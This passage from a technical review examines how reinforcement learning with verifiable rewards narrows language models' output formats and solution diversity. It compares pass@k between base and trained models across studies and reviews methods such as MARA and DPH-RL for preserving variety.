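Here q is the probability of choosing the option, μ is how often it leads to a correct answer, and μ̄ is the model's overall accuracy. Training makes an option less likely if it is less accurate than average, no matter how common it is. Some of the narrowing in format is therefore useful, because the model drops formats in which it makes more mistakes.

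Training can also settle on the worse format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with similar proportions and was still more accurate in TinyGSM's format. Yet training moved it to OpenMathInstruct1's format, and it finished less accurate than the other model. The formula predicts the opposite, but it treats each format's accuracy as fixed, and training can improve one format faster than another. The outcome also depended on model size, with 1-billion-parameter models tending to settle on plain language, even in one case where it was the rarest format at the start.

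Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, saw a similar change in Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models that solve some problems in code and others in plain language. During GRPO training, code gradually disappeared from the answers to Minerva, a set of technical problems that the model did not train on. Training rewarded plain language because it had been more accurate on the training problems, and the habit carried over to Minerva, where code had been more accurate. Overall accuracy on Minerva still rose from 16.8% to 24.0% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the other gains from training outweighed the loss from the change of format.

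### How learning one problem can harm another

All of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so an update on one problem changes its answers to others. Nguyen and colleagues call the harmful part of this *negative interference*. If training on output y to problem x has advantage A and a small learning rate η, the change in the log-probability of output y′ to another problem x′ is approximately

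$$\eta\, A\; \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x')$$

Each gradient is the direction in which moving the weights makes that output more likely. Reinforcing y also makes y′ more likely if the two directions agree, and less likely if they conflict.

Calculating this for every pair of outputs would take too much computation, so Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect directly. They had the base model write four answers to each training problem, then tracked the probability of those answers as GRPO trained the model on about 40,000 problems. Updates had a growing effect on answers outside the current batch, and the base model's correct answers became steadily less likely. Between pairs of checkpoints, pass@128 fell more when the probability of correct answers to test problems fell more.

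Any policy that differs from the base model must assign the base model's outputs a lower average log-probability than the base model does, but this is guaranteed only for correct and incorrect outputs taken together. The filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on being correct, would make every correct output more likely. The fall that Nguyen and colleagues measured among correct answers is therefore a departure from that target. It does not show that the model can no longer solve those problems, since it may solve them with different text.

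Clipping gives little protection here because it limits changes in probability only for tokens in the current batch. The share of tokens that exceeded the limit stayed stable in the training batch but kept growing in the base model's saved answers.

Besides interference, the reward for formatting probably influenced unsolved problems in these runs. Nguyen and colleagues gave a wrong answer a reward of −0.5 if it was in the required box and −1 if it was not. In a group of eight answers, all wrong and six of them boxed, each boxed answer would get an advantage of more than 0.5, so the update would reinforce wrong answers for their formatting.

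*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* found that when a model loses variety on questions it has solved, it also loses variety on questions it hasn't. The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the base model Qwen-2.5-7B with a reward of either 1 or 0, using two training sets, one of 7,500 competition problems and a harder one of 3,840. The paper measured variety as the number of different final answers, counting mathematically equal answers as one. On an unsolved question every answer so far is wrong, so a less varied model repeats its mistakes and has fewer chances to reach the right answer. Before reinforcement learning, the base models already gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even in large samples.

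### Training on problems the model has mastered

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity to updates from which the model has little left to learn. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The share of problems with at least seven correct rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Over the last 15 passes, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on new problems stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 37.3% to 37.7% over the same passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

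If the goal is to solve as many problems as possible within 256 attempts, training stops being useful much sooner. A model that solves a problem one time in eight will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts. Yuan and colleagues conclude that once a single rollout in eight is correct, more training on that problem doesn't help with this goal, so most RLVR updates can only narrow the policy.

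This goes slightly too far, because one success in eight can be luck. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, it has a 4% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but only a 72% chance in 256, so further training on that problem could still help. On average, though, Yuan and colleagues are right that problems with no successes have far more to gain. They estimate that the same increase in success rate raises pass@256 about 32 times as much on a problem with no successes as on a problem with one.

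The overtraining that Yuan and colleagues describe also depends partly on the algorithm. The run's final scores match those of the study's REINFORCE baseline, which gives correct rollouts a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. Under that rule, a group of eight correct rollouts still pushes the policy towards the solutions it already gives. In GRPO such a group contributes nothing, so some of the overtraining would not occur in the same way.

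To test which updates lower pass@256, they trained separate models, each only on problems with a particular number of correct rollouts out of eight. Training on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks, while training on problems with more correct rollouts could lower it, with larger losses at higher success rates. This is the closest to a controlled experiment on the question, but it varies both how well the model already solves the problems and the direction of the updates. Every update makes an answer less likely when all eight rollouts are wrong, and more likely when all eight are right. The losses could therefore come from training on problems the model has already mastered, or from reinforcing correct answers, if that narrows a model more than discouraging wrong ones.

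### Problems the model solves only occasionally

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Todd Zhou (2026) examined which problems a model gets worse at after training. He sorted 3,000 problems by how often the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved them, then trained the model with GRPO three times, using different random seeds. The base model solved what he calls *boundary* problems in about 0.2% to 10% of attempts. GRPO lowered pass@256 on these by 39 percentage points on average and left only 19% of the base model's entropy.

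He argues that most groups of rollouts for such a problem contain no correct answer and so give no signal, while updates on easier problems keep changing the shared weights. The model may then stop producing the rare correct answer before training has reinforced it, much as in Nguyen and colleagues' account of interference.

Pass@256 would fall mostly on boundary problems whatever the cause. If the success rate on an easy problem fell from 60% to 5%, the model would still almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts. On a problem the base model never solves, pass@256 is already zero and cannot fall. Only problems in between can show a large fall, so the pattern is weaker evidence for the explanation than it appears.

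The paper's counts are also inconsistent. On average, it lists 654 boundary problems that the base model solved and the trained model did not, but only 201 problems in the whole set that fit that description. The whole set includes the boundary problems, so its count should be at least as large. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

One of Todd Zhou's control runs conflicts with the overtraining account. He removed from training every problem that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, about 70% of the total. Pass@256 on boundary problems then fell by 12 points instead of 39. If mastered problems caused most of the harm, the fall should have been larger, because training was concentrated on easier problems. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, had found that training on problems with no successes helped.

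The results may differ because the algorithms handle hard problems differently. When Yuan and colleagues trained on problems the model never solved, the training only discouraged wrong answers. GRPO learns from a hard problem only when a rollout is correct, and then reinforces that rollout very strongly. A few lucky solutions could therefore narrow a GRPO-trained model's output more than repeated practice on easy problems would. Todd Zhou ran the control only once, so the disagreement could also be due to chance.

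## Whether trained models can solve fewer problems than their base models

Interference and overtraining can each leave a trained model unable to solve problems that its base model could solve. In 2025, Yue and colleagues tested for this in models that other teams had trained with RLVR. They gave each model and its starting model up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and found that the starting models solved more problems.

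### The original comparison

| Starting model | Trained version | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo | Six mathematics sets, from GSM8K to AIME 2024 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | AIME 2024 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO | AIME 2024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Code-R1 | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench |

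The mathematics models went straight from pretraining to RLVR, using GRPO or a close relative, but the programming model Code-R1 started from an instruction-tuned model and DeepCoder from a *distilled* one (fine-tuned on solutions written by a stronger model). Yue and colleagues explain that RLVR for code tends to be unstable and less effective when it starts from a purely pretrained model. The programming results therefore show what RLVR does after supervised training, which may already have removed much of the variety in the models' output.

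Each pair of models got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and sampled at temperature 0.6. Worked examples usually help base models, so leaving them out, if anything, disadvantaged the base models. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger sets and 1,024 on the small, hard ones.

The trained models did better than their base models in every comparison when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem, or roughly 24 of the 272 problems. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO led their base models by nearly 30 points with one attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts increased.

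The trained models mostly solved problems that their starting models could also solve. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Results were similar on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming-contest problems. In one block of about 50 problems, the instruction-tuned model solved 23 and Code-R1 solved 20, only one of which the instruction-tuned model had not solved.

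*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, University of Tokyo, 2026) examines a similar question with 256 attempts per problem and models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The study grouped correct answers by how similar their text was. On HumanEval, the average number of groups per problem fell from 23.6 to 5.8 when RLVR followed pretraining, and from 48.9 to 26.6 when it followed distillation. The number of groups also fell in most of the mathematics tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter models. Text similarity is a crude measure of how much two programs differ, and a problem is still solved if its correct answers fall into fewer groups. The study is therefore more direct evidence that RLVR narrows the range of correct answers than that it shrinks the set of problems a model can solve.

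### One run, step by step

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. They trained it on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on another 821.

| Step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
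| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. The trade-off is clearer on the new problems, where the first 150 steps raised accuracy by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8 points, or about seven problems. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. Most of the loss in pass@256 came after most of the gain in accuracy, as we would expect from the overtraining account.

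A comparison of six algorithms (GRPO, PPO, RLOO, ReMax, REINFORCE++ and DAPO) suggests that the choice of algorithm matters less than the length of training. GRPO's scores are from step 150. On new problems, the six models trained with these algorithms had a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model, and three scored slightly above it. On MATH500, all six scored slightly above it. After this much RLVR, the models could still solve about as many problems as the base model. Yue and colleagues emphasize that even the best algorithm solved only 28.1% of the new problems on the first attempt, 41 points below the base model's pass@256.

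Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. Kirk and colleagues found a similarly surprising result with RLHF. A penalty this weak should have little effect, so the result may reflect variation between runs. Using 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 raised pass@128, but that run stopped at 220 steps with lower accuracy, so the model may have had less time to lose the ability to solve some problems.

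### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Yue and colleagues go further than saying that the solvable set shrinks. They argue that the reasoning of RLVR models was already present in the base model, and they test this with *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

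A perplexity of 1.25 means that the model gave each token a probability of 80% on average (geometric mean). Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions, as we would expect if training had only made the base model's likely outputs more likely. But the test used 16 solutions from each model to two AIME problems, which is too small a sample to show that the same is true of all the trained model's solutions.

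Distillation, unlike RLVR, expanded the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k, whereas the same base model trained with RLVR did not. Distillation trained the model on methods from outside its own distribution, while RLVR trained it only on its own attempts.

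Low entropy seems to explain only part of the losses. A model that samples less varied text has fewer chances to find a rare solution, so Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's. On AMC23, a set of problems from another American competition, this took a temperature of 0.9. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

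Matching token entropy does not restore lost methods, though. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash?* that token entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, can rise while the variety of final answers falls. The 32-billion-parameter DAPO model had higher average token entropy than its base model (0.29 compared with 0.18) but lower entropy in its final answers (0.61 compared with 1.61).

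### What it means to stay within the base model

The theoretical case concerns a model's *support*, the set of outputs it gives a probability above zero. Matsutani and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues with showing that RLVR cannot go beyond the support of its base model. On-policy training reinforces only what the model samples, and a model never samples an output whose probability is zero. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the same result, because it multiplies the base model's probabilities, so any that are zero stay zero.

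The argument is correct but rules out almost nothing. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the support contains every text that fits within the output limit, including correct proofs of conjectures that nobody has proved. The revised version of *The Invisible Leash?* acknowledges this and instead considers which problems a model solves with a probability high enough to matter. It notes that training can raise a negligible probability to a useful one without changing the support.

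In practice, a solution that the base model produces once in ten billion attempts will still not turn up in training. But a model can learn the parts of a solution without sampling the whole. Suppose a problem needs five steps, and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time, independently. It solves the problem with probability 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If training on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the model will solve this one 3% of the time, even though no rollout contained the solution. Whether RLVR expands what a model can do therefore depends largely on how well learning carries over from one problem to others. This transfer is possible because problems share the same weights, which is also what causes interference.

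### What a large number of attempts can show

If a model fails k times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/k. A model with that rate would fail all k attempts about 5% of the time. The table gives 3/k for the numbers of attempts that studies commonly use. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the table also gives the chance that random guessing would find the right answer.

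| Attempts | Highest success rate consistent with no successes | Chance of guessing an AIME answer |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 6% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 12% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 64% |
| 8,192 | 0.04% | 99.97% |

A problem counted as unsolved at 256 attempts is one the model solves less than about 1% of the time, so a problem can leave the solvable set when its success rate falls from 2% to 0.1%. That drop matters to someone who samples 256 times, but the model can still occasionally solve the problem.

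The last column shows why AIME is a poor test at very large k. Models do not guess uniformly, but a model whose wrong answers vary widely will reach the right number by luck more often than one that repeats the same mistake. Luck could explain some of the base models' lead on AIME. Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing the AIME 2024 problems that the base model sometimes answered correctly without any reasoning. The base model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18 problems. Programming tests largely avoid the problem of lucky guesses.

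The sampling settings can also affect the measured loss. Yue and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Matsutani and colleagues all sampled with a *top-p* of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. Suppose a trained model assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two methods at a single token. A temperature of 0.6 changes these to 97.5% and 2.5%, and top-p then removes the second method, so it would never appear, however many attempts were made. If a base model splits the same choice 70 to 30, both methods remain. The same settings therefore penalise a narrower distribution more, and part of the measured loss may disappear when sampling at temperature 1 without top-p.

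The result can also depend on the prompt. The Lean prover's base model proved nothing in Burton's tests, but it proved many of the same theorems when the prompt included example proofs.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overstates the ability of base models because it counts correct answers reached through bad reasoning. Their alternative, *CoT-Pass@k*, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each chain several times, and reported results under lenient, majority and strict rules for combining the verdicts.

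They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained by DAPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@k for both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the answers.

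The advantage did not appear on MATH500 or AMC23, where the base model solved most problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts, or on Minerva, where the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to a mismatch with DAPO's training problems, which were all mathematics with whole-number answers, while many Minerva problems are from physics. Their method therefore does not overturn the finding that base models can solve more Minerva problems than trained models.

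They also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts reason soundly, and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 20% of the rest. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.41, and its standard deviation is 0.49. In a large group, a sound attempt then has an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.41)/0.49, or 1.0, and an unsound one has −0.43. But an unsound attempt that reaches the right answer still gets the full reward, and a problem with no correct rollouts produces no update. The theorem explains why reasoning improves on problems the model sometimes solves, but does not imply the model will solve more problems.

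The language model used as a judge can also accept a flawed chain of reasoning or reject a terse but valid one. Yue and colleagues read the solutions themselves and found sound reasoning for most of the problems they checked, although they checked few problems and used a 7-billion-parameter model. Both sets of results can be right, because guessing probably accounts for much of the base model's lead on AIME at large k, but much less of its lead on tests with answers that are harder to guess.

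This objection hardly applies to code, and Wen and colleagues tested only mathematics. They cite the AceReason-Nemotron paper, which reported that the trained model kept its lead over its starting model on LiveCodeBench v6 as the number of attempts per problem grew. But when Wu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on 131 of those problems with up to 2,048 attempts, the trained model solved 63.4% and its starting model solved 64.1%.

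### Longer training on more varied tasks

ProRL, developed at Nvidia, is the best-known attempt to show that RLVR can expand the solvable set. Its developers suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too early and had covered only one subject. They trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for much longer, on tasks that included logic puzzles. They kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model so that the policy could move further from its starting point.

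*The Invisible Leash?* tests ProRL alongside other models. Four of ProRL's eight authors, including the first, also worked on this later paper. Wu and colleagues sampled up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 2,048 for most other tasks. They counted the problems that only the trained model solved (gained) and those that only its starting model solved (lost).

| Trained model | Gained, all tests | Lost, all tests | Gained, LiveCodeBench v5 | Lost, LiveCodeBench v5 |
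|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 36 | 163 | 10 | 21 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 | not listed | not listed |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 | 5 | 6 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | 5 | 7 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 | not tested | not tested |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 | not tested | not tested |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, but the losses are out of about 3,000 problems, and each trained model could still solve between 93% and 99% of the problems its starting model could. Sampling the same model twice would also produce gains and losses by chance, in roughly equal numbers. ProRL's losses exceed its gains by far too much to be chance, but chance could easily explain Phi-4's 23 losses and 16 gains, and the LiveCodeBench results for the two 7-billion-parameter models. The second version of ProRL had 12 more gains and 12 more losses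 than the first.

Some of the gains look solid. On three puzzle tasks, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model through the largest number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model could already do the individual steps but rarely put them all together. They also suspect that formatting played a part, because ProRL had trained on these puzzles' answer format and the starting model had not. They therefore rewrote the prompts and accepted more ways of writing an answer before counting correct ones. Without such corrections, problems that ProRL solved only because it had learned the format would be counted as evidence of new reasoning.

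On other puzzles, the base model matched or overtook ProRL when both were given many attempts. ProRL solved 96% of one set of hard graph-colouring problems on its first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the base model solved 40%.

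Wu and colleagues also measured each model's perplexity on solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4; lower perplexity means the model gives a solution higher probability. On AIME 2024 problems that the base model solved but ProRL did not, perplexity rose from 1.70 under the base model to 2.12 under ProRL. On olympiad problems that only ProRL solved, it fell from 1.65 to 1.38. Training made good solutions more likely on some problems and less likely on others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that RLVR only makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve.

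### Skills that combine

A model that can learn steps separately and then join them should be able to solve problems it could not solve before. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Lifan Yuan and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) argues that this happens. *Select and Improve* (2026) summarises the result as showing that RLVR can teach a model to combine basic skills it already has. *Composition-RL* (2026) notes that the evidence comes from a controlled, synthetic setting and from training on problems that require combining skills.

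*Select and Improve* obtained a different result with chains of short algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. All the models had learned the individual steps in SFT. RLVR on chains of three to five parts worked well if SFT had also included some two-part chains. Without the two-part chains, RLVR brought no improvement, probably because a model that never completes a chain has no correct rollouts to learn from. In this setting, RLVR could only extend an existing ability to combine skills.

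Training a model on separate skills does not reliably teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on isolated mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but failed most problems that needed two at once. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practice on individual skills did not reliably improve performance on tasks that combined them, although practice on the combined tasks did improve the individual skills.

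Training on combined problems can help a great deal. *Composition-RL* trained models on pairs of existing problems, joined so that the second needed the answer to the first, and then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4% on these chains, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RLVR, and a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) saw models trained on Countdown solve larger puzzles than those in training, using arrangements of operations they had not seen before.

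These figures show that RLVR can transfer skills to harder problems, as the five-step example requires. But they don't include a comparison with the base model at large k, so a base model given thousands of attempts might have solved some of the same problems.

### A curriculum with a teacher

The largest reported expansion comes from a June 2026 method that combines RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, described in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A group of all-wrong rollouts gives GRPO no training signal, so Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first sample each training problem 256 times to measure how hard it is for the model. They then fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 10 problems it rarely solves and 10 it narrowly fails to solve, and run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They do all this three times.

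The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics tests, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models left 538 problems unsolved, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed about 38 that they had solved before.

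The starting models' scores seem too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to judge competition mathematics, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. A length limit that cut off its answers could explain such low scores from a strong reasoning model, and part of the gain could then come from learning to finish within the limit. The experiment also lacks a version with the teacher's solutions but no curriculum, so it cannot show which of the two produced the gain. Distillation already expands the set of problems a model can solve, and the striking claim is that a few dozen solutions are enough. Cai and colleagues did not test programming.

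### Agents that look things up

A model that uses tools receives new information between steps, so what it writes no longer depends only on its own distribution. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* using *PASS@(k,T)*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use. Some questions need at least two rounds. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first look up who the director is, so one search per attempt is not enough, however many attempts it gets.

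The researchers trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions with GRPO, giving it a tool that searched ten paragraphs per question. They then took 64 samples per problem on 100 test problems of each kind, allowing up to five rounds of searching.

| Test problems | Starting model | After GRPO | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
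| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the two models did about equally well with one or a few attempts, and the trained model's lead grew with more attempts. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions reduced the total to 73, so seeing the data does not alone explain the extra problems the trained model solved.

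The lead is four problems out of 100. In the mathematics row, six problems changed between solved and unsolved even though the training included no mathematics, which gives an idea of the noise. A split of five to one would arise by chance about a fifth of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The two search rows together, at ten to two, are more persuasive. Zhai and colleagues define an expansion as a problem that the starting model cannot solve with any number of attempts, which 64 samples cannot establish. They also conclude that GRPO shifted the agent towards strategies it already had, and that the agent mainly became better at using what it found. They tested no programming tasks, although an agent that runs its code and reads the error messages gets new information in much the same way.

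### When the solvable set shrinks, holds or grows

Long training on a fixed set of problems tends to reduce the number of problems a model can solve. The run by Yue and colleagues is one example. In another, Wu and colleagues followed a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO. Its pass@256 on olympiad problems fell by 2.5 points in the first 150 steps and by 5.8 in the next 150. On two other tests, the model solved more problems partway through the run than at the start, but fewer than at the start by the end. Choosing the checkpoint with the best pass@1, as is usual, would miss such a peak.

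The set of problems a model can solve stays roughly the same when training is short, or when the base model can already solve nearly every problem in the test. The two 14-billion-parameter models that Wu and colleagues tested could still solve 99% of the problems their base models could solve. They might lose more on harder tests, where more problems are near the limit of the model's ability.

Plain RLVR does not always shrink the set of problems a model can solve. In the 15 combinations of model and test that Cai and colleagues report, it raised pass@256 in seven, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in two. Pass@256 fell on all three tests for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and rose on all three for Qwen3-8B. The gains may be largest where the starting model often fails for superficial reasons. In Zhou and Li's Countdown run, for example, the solvable set grew while the model was learning to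 write valid answers, and then began to shrink.

Training is most likely to expand the set of problems a model can solve when it supplies something the model would rarely produce on its own, such as a teacher's solutions, examples of combined skills or the results of a search. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and with DAPO on the same 103,000 problems, then tested each model on 675 olympiad problems with 256 attempts per problem. The SFT model solved 49 problems that the base model could not and failed on 25 that the base model had solved. For DAPO, the figures were 25 and 61. SFT does not always help, as the results for search agents show, and DAPO did better than SFT on several tests when few attempts were allowed.

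All these models are open and fairly small, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Nobody outside the companies can run the same comparison on the frontier models that have solved open problems, because their base models are not public. The evidence for programming is even thinner, and it conflicts. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found either a small loss or no clear change at large k, all in models that had already had supervised training. The AceReason-Nemotron paper reported a lasting lead on LiveCodeBench v6, but Wu and colleagues did not find one in the 7-billion-parameter version. The curriculum and search-agent studies did not test code.

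## Ways to train and sample for more variety

Methods for preserving variety act on different causes of narrowing. Some change the policy that training aims for, and some change how much credit each correct rollout gets. Others bring back solutions that the model has stopped producing, or change how people sample from a finished model. Most are small changes to GRPO, and most of their tests compare them with plain GRPO. A method can beat GRPO and still leave the model less varied than it was before reinforcement learning.

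### Aiming for an even split

When all correct answers earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's proportions among them. GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the best policy divides its probability evenly instead. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), looks through each batch for the correct rollout z that is most likely under the reference model. Every correct rollout y then gets the reward

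$$\bar{r}(y) = R(z) + \beta\left(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$$

With this reward, the product that sets each answer's probability in the formula for the best policy is the same for every correct answer:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\bar{r}(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, e^{R(z)/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives one correct answer with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.03, the rarer one gets a bonus of β ln 10. That is 0.092 at β = 0.04 and 0.0023 at β = 0.001. The method adds almost no computation, because a KL penalty already requires the reference probabilities.

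GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on producing a random 1 or 2, a task where nearly every ordinary run had ended up giving only one number. With MARA, many runs gave the two about equally often and still learned the required format. They also used MARA to train a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model. A reward model not used in training scored its answers at 1.45 with a reverse KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward one, compared with 1.32 after GRPO. The number of distinct answers rose from 3.96 with GRPO to 4.14 with the reverse penalty and 4.62 with the forward one, but with standard errors of about 0.25, even the larger gain could be chance. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4–12% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, though the molecules were not structurally more varied.

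None of these tests involved long solutions, where MARA may work less well. The bonus depends on the probability of the whole text, and longer texts are generally less probable. If one correct proof is 200 nats less likely than another, its bonus is 0.2 larger at β = 0.001, even if it is the same proof with more words.

### Rehearsing the starting model's answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, keep a KL-type term but apply it only to problems the starting model already solves reliably. Their method, DPH-RL, first samples eight answers to each training problem from the starting model. Problems with at least six or seven correct answers, depending on the model, go into a "near-perfect" set. The method then samples one more answer to each of these problems and stores it if it is correct.

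During training, the remaining problems get ordinary reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The near-perfect problems get no reward at all, only a loss for moving away from the starting model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\text{hard problems}) + \eta\, D(\text{near-perfect problems})$$

One version uses the forward KL divergence for D. Since the starting model is fixed, minimising this divergence amounts to fine-tuning the policy on the starting model's stored answers. Another version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both the policy and the starting model with their average. Neither version needs to run the starting model during training, so both use about as much compute as GRPO.

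Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, using problems from the BIRD benchmark. They tested it on BIRD, another SQL benchmark called Spider, and six mathematics sets. For single attempts, the model always chose the most likely token. The number of attempts in the mathematics column ranged from 8 to 64, depending on the set.

| Model | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
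|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

DPH-RL beat GRPO in every column. It still lost some of the starting model's pass@16 on both SQL benchmarks, but it kept nearly all of the model's mathematical ability, which GRPO's SQL training had damaged. When Li, Zhou and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, both methods lowered Llama's average pass@k and raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's. Llama's average was 55.1% before training, 51.8% after GRPO and 54.2% after the Jensen–Shannon version of DPH-RL. For Qwen, the figures were 65.4%, 67.7% and 70.7%.

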